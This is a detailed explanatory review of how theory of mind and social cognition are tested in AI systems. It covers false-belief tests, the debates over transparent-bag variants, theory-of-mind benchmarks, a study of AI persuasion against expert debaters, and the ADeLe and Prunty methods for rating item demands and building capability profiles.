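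As a third control, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues made a text version of the Director Task, with typed characters in place of the picture of the shelves. The models did better on this version, so poor vision explains some of their errors. It can't explain all of them, because the models still did worse when their view differed from the director's. The text version removes the need to recognise objects in an image, but it still makes some spatial demands because a model has to read a grid.

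In a simulated world, the equivalent control keeps the movement the same and changes only what the system can see. Animal-AI has both opaque and transparent walls, so an evaluator could put food behind each in turn. If a system reaches the food nine times out of ten behind a transparent wall but only two times out of ten behind an opaque one, hiding the food is the likely cause of the failures. If it succeeds only two times out of ten with each wall, the evaluator has learned about its steering rather than its understanding of object permanence.

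Prunty and colleagues report low object-permanence estimates for six AI systems. Their battery consists of written questions, so the low estimates can't be due to misread pictures or trouble using controls. For the same reason, the estimates are poor evidence of whether a system with a camera could keep track of a parcel that passes behind a pillar.

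## How is social cognition defined and tested in AI systems?

Social cognition is the ability to understand other people and respond to them appropriately. It has at least four parts, and a manager who has to tell a colleague that their project is cancelled uses all of them. The manager notices the colleague's cheerful tone (social perception), works out that they haven't heard the news (theory of mind), expects them to be upset after a year's work (emotion understanding), and chooses when and how to tell them (social skill).

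Burnell and colleagues include emotions among the mental states that theory of mind covers, along with beliefs, desires and intentions, and have no separate heading for emotion understanding. Under social skills they list cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion, and they note that the last two could count as harmful capabilities in some contexts. Prunty and colleagues list none of these four skills, but their social family includes language, which they define as communicating information between people. They later merged theory of mind, emotion perception and empathy into a "social cognition" capability and kept language separate. Their profiles can therefore indicate whether a system understands why a customer is angry, but not whether it could negotiate a settlement.

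Written tests cover only part of social cognition. A system reading that someone frowned doesn't have to interpret a face. A correct multiple-choice answer shows only that the system can identify a feeling, but Prunty and colleagues' definition of empathy also includes "connecting with" it.

### The false-belief test

The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. This is hard to test because a chimpanzee that expects a keeper to look for a banana in the cupboard may be tracking what the keeper believes or only where the banana is. Several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, replied that a good test needs someone with a false belief, because the two explanations predict different behaviour only when the belief is false.

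Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner created a false-belief test for children in 1983, with a story about a boy called Maxi whose chocolate is moved while he is away. The best-known version, from 1985, is about Sally and Anne.

| Event | Where the marble is | Where Sally believes it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sally puts her marble in a basket | Basket | Basket |
| Sally leaves the room | Basket | Basket |
| Anne moves the marble to a box | Box | Basket |
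| Sally comes back | Box | Basket |

The examiner asks where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, but a child who goes by their own knowledge will say the box. Examiners usually also ask where the marble really is and where it was at the start, since a child who lost track of the story could say "basket" by accident. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that theory of mind typically develops between the ages of three and seven.

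*CogToM* (2026), a benchmark based on research with people, distinguishes this test of location from several related ones. In a content test, a familiar container holds something unexpected, such as sweets in a crayon box, and the test-taker must say what someone who hasn't opened it will expect to find. A second-order test is about a belief about a belief. If Sally had secretly watched through the window, she would know that the marble was in the box, but Anne would still believe that Sally expected it to be in the basket.

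### Early successes and the transparent bag

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could pass false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-old children. The version of the study published in 2024 found that the newer GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski argued that researchers had to either trust the tests and accept that language models had theory of mind, or deny that and reconsider what the tests had been measuring in children.

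Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded by changing the stories. In one of Kosinski's items, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside and reads the label, so she should believe that the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99%. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made the bag out of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the right answer is "popcorn", but GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate". It did the same after three other changes.

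| Change to the story | What Sam should believe is in the bag | GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | The label gives her no reason to expect chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

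GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake in a story where John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself. It seems to name the original location in any story of this kind. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, most training data probably includes well-known false-belief stories and their answers.

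The result for the transparent bag depended on how Ullman asked the question. When GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what Sam loves eating, it favoured popcorn with a probability of 58%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure here too, apparently because an accidental extra space in the prompt changed the answer to chocolate. If one space can change the outcome, a single pass or failure is weak evidence either way.

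Ullman rejected Kosinski's choice. Someone who has memorised 100 simple multiplications might get them all right and then fail on 213 × 261. Their average score would be above 99%, even though they had never learned to multiply. Ullman argued that a few revealing failures should therefore count for more than a high average. A test can be informative about children, who are unlikely to have memorised it, and still be misleading about a machine.

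### What a pass or a failure means

Later work complicated both Ullman's conclusion and Kosinski's. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story step by step to find out why models failed. They concluded that models often did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A system could lack this everyday knowledge about objects and seeing but still reason well about beliefs.

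Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) review the dispute in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* and argue that researchers disagreed partly because they meant different things by "having" theory of mind. Those who reported success mostly asked whether a model gives the same answers as people, while those who reported failure mostly asked whether it reaches them by a similar process. A model could match people's answers without using a similar process, so both groups could be right. Hu and colleagues think evaluators should focus on the process, because nobody can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

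A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. If a story says that Anne left her fork in the kitchen and that Sally then moved it to the bedroom, a model can correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just from knowing that forks are usually kept there. A company may also train a model on altered versions of the test stories after critics publish them. The model then answers those versions correctly, although its general method hasn't changed.

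A model can also fail a test for reasons other than weak social cognition. Altered stories tend to be longer and to require more knowledge, and people do worse on them too, though not as badly as the models did. The wording can also mislead. One altered item describes a hard drive whose label "confusingly" says that it holds video files. A reader may take that word to mean that someone will be confused, and overlook the boss who explains what is really on the drive. Hu and colleagues recommend adding control questions to check for such extra demands, comparing models with people's actual scores, and using open models that nobody can update between tests.

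By late 2026, the classic theory-of-mind test no longer separated language models from people. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) takes the models' success as given and examines how they achieve it. In the open models examined, it was partly through components that also handle outdated photographs and computer code. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which a program searched for especially difficult stories, with people entering, leaving, talking and moving objects. On those stories, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell to 9%. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so this result is little evidence about current systems, but it shows how much scores can differ between standard and difficult stories.

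### What four benchmarks count as success

Newer benchmarks require more than a single correct answer to a false-belief question like the one about the marble in the Sally-Anne test. Four of them, BigToM, FANToM, OpenToM and EmoBench, supply about 31% of the items in Prunty and colleagues' battery, and each has a different standard of success.

BigToM, which Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues published in 2023, generates short stories from a template that links what a character wants, sees, believes and does. In one story, a co-worker swaps the oat milk in a barista's jug for almond milk, and the barista either sees the swap or doesn't. The AI system has to choose what the barista believes or will do in each version, so a system that always assumes the character is mistaken will get the version where the barista sees the swap wrong.

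FANToM, by Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), uses conversations in which people leave, miss something and return. Several types of question cover the missed information, such as what the absent person believes and which people could answer a question about it. The strictest score gives credit only when all the answers are right. A system fails, for example, if it correctly says that Linda doesn't know the breed of a dog but then lists her among those who do. A system that had kept track of Linda's knowledge would not contradict itself in this way.

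Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wrote longer stories for OpenToM and gave the characters personalities and preferences. Some questions are about where a character thinks an object is, and others are about how the character would feel about what someone else did with it. The score gives equal weight to each possible answer, so a system can't do well by always choosing the most common one.

EmoBench, by Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024), tests reasoning about emotions in two parts. One requires the system to identify both what a person feels and why. The other asks for the most effective response to an emotional problem, so success partly depends on agreeing with the people who wrote the test. People from different families or cultures might reasonably choose different ways to comfort a friend.

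Prunty and colleagues' method records only whether a system passed each item. Unless they treated each set of FANToM questions as one item, their estimates give credit for the inconsistent answers that FANToM's strictest score excludes.

### Acting on beliefs

All four benchmarks use questions about minds, but an assistant also has to act on the answers. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 could track people's beliefs but struggled to choose suitable actions. *EnactToM* (2026) reports that several newer models also did much better on questions about beliefs than on tasks that required acting on them.

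Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested the difference by putting the model in Anne's position. The model receives a goal, such as making Ava believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. It can't talk to Ava, so it has to do this by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. One solution is to bring Ava into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her out, and then move the machine to the lobby. The plan fails if the model moves the machine too early or lets Ava into the lobby afterwards.

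Six models attempted 600 tasks of this kind, each with up to three such goals. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to do better than the human participants, though its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. The comparison is only approximate because the 40 participants used a click-and-drag display, only one person attempted each task, and anyone who failed two simple practice tasks could not take part. Both people and models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, probably because creating a false belief requires hiding something.

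Each task also had a question-and-answer version. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success with false beliefs were about eight times higher when it answered questions than when it had to act. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so the gap may be closing, and newer models have since replaced the ones Slater and colleagues tested. Still, Prunty and colleagues based their high social-cognition estimates for six systems on written questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show that such scores can overstate what a system can do when it has to act.

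### Persuasion as a social skill

Persuasion is easier to measure than most social skills, because researchers can ask people their opinion before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this method in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

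The human persuaders had strong incentives. Some came from the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
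|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

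When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they did not detect any effect on a new decision about donating.

### Is persuasion evidence of theory of mind?

One answer is that persuasion depends on theory of mind, because a persuader has to work out what someone believes, why they believe it and which argument they would accept. Burnell and colleagues treat both persuasion and theory of mind as parts of social cognition. Participants in the donation experiment also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. Hu and colleagues distinguish two meanings of having theory of mind, the first of which is producing the same results as people who have it. Under that meaning, there is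 a strong case that an AI that persuades better than expert debaters has theory of mind.

The other answer is that the AI won by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of people and AI models, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a person or an AI made no clear difference.

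A persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely to make one that matters to the listener, even without knowing anything about that person. Telling stories, appealing to shared values and listening carefully seem to require more insight into the other person than citing facts does, but human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on these methods did no better than those who relied on facts. High ratings for empathy are also weak evidence of social insight, because people may think well of anyone who has just convinced them.

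The second answer fits the evidence better, but it doesn't show that the AI lacks theory of mind. Even at human speed, the AI matched debaters who have it. The experiments didn't require the AI to understand its listener, since the same facts might have persuaded almost anyone. A better test would use two people who oppose a policy for different reasons, such as its cost and its effect on privacy. After the AI talked to each of them, researchers would show its messages to new participants, half with the original listener's objection and half with the other one. If the messages worked equally well on both groups, the AI's success would not have depended on understanding what its listener believed.

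## How are test items rated for the capabilities they demand, and how do the ratings form clusters?

To turn test results into a capability profile, researchers need to know how much of each capability every item demands. Benchmarks come with correct answers but seldom with this information, so someone has to read and rate each item, a process called demand annotation.

### ADeLe's rubrics

Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each of ADeLe's 18 dimensions. Each rubric describes the dimension and six levels of demand, from 0 (none) to 5 or more (very high), with three example tasks for each level. A language model reads one rubric and one test item, reasons step by step, and then rates the item's demand on that dimension with a number.

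The ADeLe battery contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, so it needed 289,944 ratings, 18 for each item. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on a single rubric. At that speed, the whole battery would take one person between 2,900 and 5,800 hours, so Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. On the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the researchers encourage others to apply the rubrics to new benchmarks.

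ADeLe's rubric for theory of mind is titled "mind modelling and social cognition". The table shortens the description of each level and gives one example.

| Level | What the task requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No thought about other minds | Solving a Sudoku alone |
| 1 | Noticing or copying other people | Following someone's gaze to find their keys |
| 2 | "Only minimal levels of mental state attribution" | Seeing that someone hitting a coconut with a rock wants the food inside |
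| 3 | Inferring a particular belief, wish or feeling | Realising that a colleague who keeps checking the time wants to leave |
| 4 | "A full theory of mind", with explicit reasoning | Predicting that Sally will look for her marble in the basket |
| 5+ | Combining the beliefs, aims and feelings of several people | Leading a negotiation between parties who misjudge one another |

Prunty and colleagues wrote rubrics for their own set of 18 capabilities. The coconut example is at level 1 on their theory-of-mind rubric, so a "level 2" does not mean the same thing in the two schemes.

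Every item gets a rating on every dimension. One ADeLe item concerns a 58-year-old male patient, and GPT-4o's ratings for it include these:

| Dimension | Level |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences (including medicine) | 5 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 |
| Attention and search | 2 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 0 |
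| Mind modelling and social cognition | 0 |

The item is about a patient, but it gets a 0 for mind modelling, presumably because the answer doesn't depend on what the patient thinks. If a system fails this item, the ratings are a reason to check its medical knowledge before its arithmetic.

An item's subject can be a poor guide to the capabilities it demands. One item asks for the smallest number of pieces produced by cutting a 2,019-sided polygon along certain diagonals. The rubrics use it as an example of level 5 for logical reasoning but only level 1 for spatio-physical reasoning, because raters have to consider the least spatial method that would work, and someone can solve this problem without picturing the polygon.

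### Do people agree with the ratings?

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of five people, all co-authors of the study. They sampled 50 items for each dimension, 900 in total, and three of the five rated each item. When the ratings differed by two levels or more, the raters met and discussed the item until they agreed. They settled smaller differences by majority vote.

The index of agreement between raters compares the spread of their ratings with the spread expected if they chose levels at random. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good. The human raters averaged 0.83 with one another before their discussions, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with the ratings they settled on afterwards. GPT-4o's lowest value was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences.

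This is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as the researchers would have. It is weaker evidence that outsiders would rate the items the same way, because the raters belonged to the team that developed the rubrics. The raters also reported that some items were beyond their expertise, so human judgement may be a poor check on the model's ratings of the hardest items, where correct ratings matter most for a strong AI system.

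### What does a level mean in human terms?

Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean roughly the same thing on every scale. They began with knowledge, where the levels correspond to elementary, middle and high school, then undergraduate and graduate study. They used figures on how many people reach each stage to estimate that each level is about ten times rarer than the one below it. About one person in ten should manage a level 2 item, one in 100 a level 3 item and one in 1,000 a level 4 item. They adopted this tenfold step as a rule of thumb for all 18 scales.

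The rule can't be right for mind modelling. It implies that only one person in 1,000 can solve the Sally-Anne story, which the rubric puts at level 4, but most children can solve it by age seven.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the rule of thumb with measurements. They collected questions that people had already answered in five public sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and the ICAR reasoning puzzles. They rated each question with ADeLe's rubrics and compared its level with the share of people who got it right.

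The people who take such tests don't represent the world's population. PISA, for example, tests only 15-year-olds. Romero and colleagues therefore gave language models each question, a description of the people tested and their success rate, and asked the models to estimate the success rate for the whole world's population. Nobody knows the true worldwide rates, so the researchers tested the method by giving the models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking for the success rate of everyone who took the test.

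On ICAR, the models' estimates were off by an average of only 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for the assumption that everyone performed like the subgroup. On TIMSS, which covers dozens of countries, the models were off by 12 to 16 points. Their estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' own results correlated at about 0.83. The models' adjustments therefore seem to have made the ranking of questions worse on the more varied test, which is a serious weakness in a method meant for the whole world.

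If ADeLe's rule of thumb were correct, each step up a scale would divide the share of people who succeed by ten. Romero and colleagues' estimates of the actual divisor vary widely:

| Dimension | Estimated divisor for each level |
|---|---|
| Volume (how long the item takes) | 32 |
| Attention and search | 17 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Comprehension and expression | About 1 |
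| Spatial reasoning | About 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Below 1 |

Going from level 1 to level 3 would make success 289 times rarer for attention (17 × 17) but only 26 times rarer for knowledge (5.1 × 5.1). A divisor of 1 means higher-rated questions were no harder for people. For mind modelling, higher-rated questions seemed easier, which Romero and colleagues attribute to having very few questions at levels 3 and 4.

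Romero and colleagues propose moving levels up or down to correct the scales. That would help if raters put items in the right order and only the spacing between levels is wrong. But a divisor near 1 could also mean that the ratings don't track what people find difficult. Until someone settles this, it isn't safe to conclude that a system at level 4 for knowledge and level 3 for spatial reasoning is, by human standards, better at knowledge.

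Prunty and colleagues wrote their rubrics with human ability roughly in mind, so that most adults could meet a level 1 demand and only a small minority could meet level 5. They avoid the problem by not treating a level as a fixed share of the population or assuming that level 4 for working memory is as demanding as level 4 for theory of mind.

### From 18 capabilities to 16

Prunty and colleagues built their battery from 22 existing benchmarks. They had GPT-4o rate a sample of 200 items from each dataset to find out how common each level of demand was. They chose a mixture that mostly followed those frequencies but included extra items at rare levels, to avoid having almost no difficult items. After they removed datasets that a computer couldn't mark, 19,576 items remained.

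OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash then rated every item on all 18 capabilities. A few ratings were missing or invalid, which reduced the final battery to 19,535 items.

Prunty and colleagues measured agreement between the two models mainly with rank correlation and weighted kappa. Rank correlation measures how similarly the raters order the items, from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Weighted kappa also depends on the levels themselves. It is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, and in the version used here a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Suppose one rater gives four items levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is 1, but weighted kappa is only 0.71 because the second rater is always one level higher.

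The table shows the results for nine of the 18 capabilities. The last column gives the share of items on which the two models' ratings were the same or one level apart.

| Capability | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.81 | 0.68 | 88% |
| Spatial reasoning and navigation | 0.72 | 0.71 | 89% |
| Procedural memory | 0.65 | 0.65 | 82% |
| Planning | 0.53 | 0.56 | 89% |
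| Cognitive flexibility | 0.40 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Working memory | 0.39 | 0.33 | 77% |
| Mental simulation | 0.38 | 0.37 | 78% |
| Attention and inhibitory control | 0.09 | 0.07 | 79% |
| Prospective memory | −0.03 | 0.15 | 82% |

Prunty and colleagues dropped a capability if both its rank correlation and its kappa were below 0.30. Only the last two in the table met that condition. A clear gap separates them from the rest, so a slightly different threshold for rank correlation would have removed the same two.

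Prunty and colleagues point out that for every capability they kept, the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the two capabilities they dropped also exceeded that figure, at 79% and 82%. When raters give most items a 1 or a 2, they will usually be within one level of each other even if they disagree about which items are harder.

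The two projects are also hard to compare because they measure agreement differently. In ADeLe, GPT-4o's agreement with people on attention was 0.86, whereas in Prunty's project GPT-4o and Gemini had a rank correlation of only 0.09 on attention and inhibitory control. Part of the difference may come from the definitions. ADeLe's definition is about finding particular details in a text, which a rater can judge from the text itself. Prunty's is about controlling one's thoughts and behaviour to stay on task, which almost any question requires to some extent. ADeLe's index also measures how close ratings are, not whether raters rank items in the same order, so it can be high when a rank correlation would be low.

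A capability that is dropped because raters disagree about it may still be important. Prunty and colleagues asked employees to divide 100 points among the capabilities that a work activity needs, and about 7 points went to the two that the researchers later dropped. As a result, an employer can't use the final profile to find out whether a system will ignore distractions.

For the other 16 capabilities, Prunty and colleagues averaged the two models' ratings. Averaging reduces the effect of each model's biases, such as GPT-4o's tendency to rate cognitive flexibility higher and Gemini's to rate semantic memory higher, but it does not correct errors that both models make.

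### From 16 capabilities to eight

Many of the remaining 16 capabilities had similar ratings across the battery. If nearly every item that needs a lot of planning also needs a lot of mental simulation, a system's failures on those items can't show which of the two it lacks. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged capabilities whose ratings rose and fell together.

Prunty and colleagues grouped the capabilities using hierarchical clustering. They first adjusted for differences in how each rater used each scale, then calculated the correlation *r* between the ratings for every pair of capabilities. The distance between two capabilities is 1 − *r*, so a correlation of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.2. The method starts with each capability in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. They stopped joining groups at a distance of 0.5.

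In an invented example, planning and mental simulation correlate at 0.7, planning and theory of mind at 0.2, and mental simulation and theory of mind at 0.1. The distances are one minus the correlations, or 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, so planning and mental simulation join first. If the distance to a group is the average distance to its members, theory of mind is 0.85 from the new group. This is above the 0.5 cutoff, so theory of mind stays separate.

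With the real ratings, this procedure produced eight groups.

| Final capability | Members | Original family of each member |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | Itself | Memory |
| Semantic memory | Itself | Memory |
| Object permanence | Itself | Object and space understanding |
| Language | Itself | Social and communicative |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind; emotion perception and empathy | Social and communicative (both) |
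| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning; functional perception | Domain-general; object and space understanding |
| Information integration and control | Working memory; cognitive flexibility; metacognition; perception and pattern recognition | Executive control (first two); domain-general; object and space understanding |
| Action planning and simulation | Planning; procedural memory; mental simulation; spatial reasoning and navigation | Executive control; memory; domain-general; object and space understanding |

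The groups formed from the ratings do not match the four families that Prunty and colleagues took from psychology. Procedural memory is grouped with planning and spatial reasoning rather than with the other kinds of memory. Working memory and planning, both forms of executive control, are in different groups, and working memory is grouped with pattern recognition. The four capabilities in the object and space family are each in a different group. Social cognition is the only merged group whose members all came from one family.

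Prunty and colleagues got eight capabilities because they stopped merging at a limit of 0.5. A higher limit would have left fewer. They justify 0.5 by saying that it groups demands that occur together but keeps the main kinds of demand distinct, which is a judgement about what makes a useful list.

Zhou and colleagues faced the same overlap in ADeLe but kept all 18 dimensions. Two of the correlations among their ratings exceeded 0.8, both involving abstraction and learning. Some items can still separate two dimensions that are this highly correlated, and they want future batteries to include more such items. Prunty and colleagues had to estimate capabilities from the items they already had, so merging dimensions was more practical.

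### What the clusters show

The clusters show which demands occur together in this battery. Because the clustering used only the ratings of the questions, and not any system's answers, it cannot show which abilities go together in AI systems. Finding out whether systems that are good at planning are also good at spatial reasoning would require a separate analysis of their scores.

Suppose a driving examiner rates test routes for how much they demand of a driver's eyesight and steering. If every difficult route is both dark and winding, the two ratings will correlate almost perfectly. That correlation comes from the examiner's choice of routes and doesn't mean that drivers with good eyesight steer well. Adding a dark, straight road and a bright, winding one would weaken the correlation, even though the drivers' abilities stayed the same.

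The mix of items in Prunty and colleagues' battery probably explains some of the groups in the same way. About a fifth of the items come from three benchmarks, PlanBench, Text Navigation and LLM BabyBench, that involve planning actions or working out where a series of moves leads. Such items can demand planning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of a procedure at once. Planning and spatial reasoning might have fallen into separate groups if the battery had included more mental rotation puzzles, which need spatial reasoning but little planning, and more timetabling problems, which need planning but little spatial reasoning.

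Prunty and colleagues say that the correlations needn't mean that the capabilities are similar in concept. The correlations may also have a cause that they don't discuss. A rater who finds an item hard overall may rate it higher on every capability, as a teacher who likes an essay may mark up both its argument and its spelling. This would make the ratings correlate even where the demands don't, and adjusting for how each rater used the scales wouldn't remove this effect.

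Merging also changes what a rating means. The demand for a merged capability is the average of the demands for its members, so an item that is very hard in one respect can look easy. For example, an item with a level 4 demand for spatial reasoning and none for planning, procedural memory or mental simulation has a demand of only 1 for action planning and simulation. Averaging may be one reason almost no item in the final battery reaches level 4 for action planning and simulation, although Prunty and colleagues attribute the shortage of high levels to the benchmarks they used.

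For an employer, the main drawback is lost detail. A low score for action planning and simulation could mean that a system plans badly, gets lost or doesn't know the procedure, and those problems matter for different jobs.

### Models rating tests for models

Both projects used language models to rate the tests that language models then took. Prunty and colleagues warn that this may be circular. If a model rates an item as demanding because similar models find it hard, the rating can't independently explain why those models fail it.

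They reply that rating an item is separate from solving it, since a rater only has to match the item to a description written by human experts. They add that earlier research has found models reliable compared with human experts in this kind of work. They conclude that this partly answers the objection.

Separating the roles rules out the crudest form of circularity, in which the rater labels items as hard because systems failed them. In ADeLe, for example, the rater saw the rubric and the item but not how any system had answered. The evidence on reliability is less convincing. The two studies that Prunty and colleagues cite are about judging chatbots' replies and conversations, not rating what a question demands. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with five people is more relevant, but it tested other rubrics on other items.

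A harder problem is that the rater and the tested system may overlook the same details. In Ullman's altered story, Sam can see popcorn through a transparent bag labeled "chocolate". If both models overlooked the word "transparent", the rater would treat the story as a test of false belief and the tested model would answer "chocolate". The profile would then record a failure of theory of mind, although the error came from missing a detail about the bag.

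Raters and tested systems are likely to share blind spots when they are closely related, as they are in both projects. One of Prunty and colleagues' two raters, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the six systems they profiled. Another of the six, GPT-4o mini, is a smaller relative of the other rater. In ADeLe, GPT-4o rated the items, helped screen out faulty ones, marked answers together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was one of the 15 models tested. Using raters from two companies, as Prunty and colleagues did, helps only where the two make different mistakes.

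Zhou and colleagues also defend ADeLe's ratings on the grounds that they help predict whether a model will pass items it hasn't seen. Good predictions show that the ratings contain useful information, but a rater that has trouble with the same things as the tested model could predict its failures very well while giving the wrong reason for them. To find such errors, people from outside the project would have to rate a sample of the items that systems failed, without knowing about the failures.

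## How is a capability profile computed from test results?

Researchers compute a capability profile by turning thousands of passes and failures on a battery of tests into one number for each capability. The DeepMind framework compares the system with people, ADeLe finds the demand level at which the system starts to fail, and the Prunty report estimates all the capabilities together from the whole pattern of results. These methods use different units, so we can't compare a figure from one method with a figure from another.

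### Comparing a system with people

Burnell and colleagues propose giving an AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks for each of the ten faculties. The system's score for a faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. If it does better than 620 out of 1,000 people on the memory tasks, it scores 62% for memory, whatever its raw score. Nobody has to rate the items' demands, but the result depends heavily on which tasks and people the evaluators choose.

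They set five conditions for the tasks:

- Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure shows where the weakness is.
- The items should stay private, to prevent contamination.
- An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
- The tasks should range from easy for people to very hard, because AI systems fail at some things that people find easy.
- The tasks should vary in format, because the quirks of any one format can raise or lower scores.

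The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Burnell and colleagues chose this standard because many real situations require knowledge and skills that people develop through formal education. In countries where many people leave school early, it is a higher standard than a sample of all adults would set.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the system may beat different people on memory than on reasoning. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, a system exactly at the median on each would beat only about one person in 1,024 on all ten. Human abilities do correlate, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties (and bell-shaped scores), the system would beat only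 one person in 11 on all ten.

The percentage of people a system outperforms is also a poor measure of how far apart two performances are. On a task where nearly every adult gets full marks, a single mistake would put a system near the bottom. Two systems that both beat everyone in the sample get the same score, even if one is far better.

Evaluators could combine several tasks into one score for a faculty by averaging the task scores. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an item-response model might be more informative. It estimates each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together, from the record of who passed which items. With any method, evaluators should report how uncertain each score is, because the tasks may be poor or may not isolate the faculty, and an AI system may give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

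Burnell and colleagues think that existing tests are too patchy to produce real profiles, and that many of the good ones are public, which leaves them open to contamination.

### The Kaggle competition

To fill some of the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a competition in March and April 2026 with Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. Burnell and colleagues invited entrants to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000, with two $10,000 awards for each faculty and four $25,000 grand prizes.

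*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, describes a planning test in which a model assigns employees to shifts. A conventional program computes the best possible schedule, so the test can score each answer from 0 to 100 instead of pass or fail. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. The test can generate new problems, which protects it against contamination. But the problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots, so part of the extra difficulty of the larger ones comes from what ADeLe calls volume rather than from planning.

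Turn Bench, a set of simple games, won one of the executive-function prizes. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two creators, describes the games. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku recognised that it had made a "critical mistake" by starting a farm that could not be ready in time, but kept building it. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. All five human testers found the battle games easy, but some leading models struggled.

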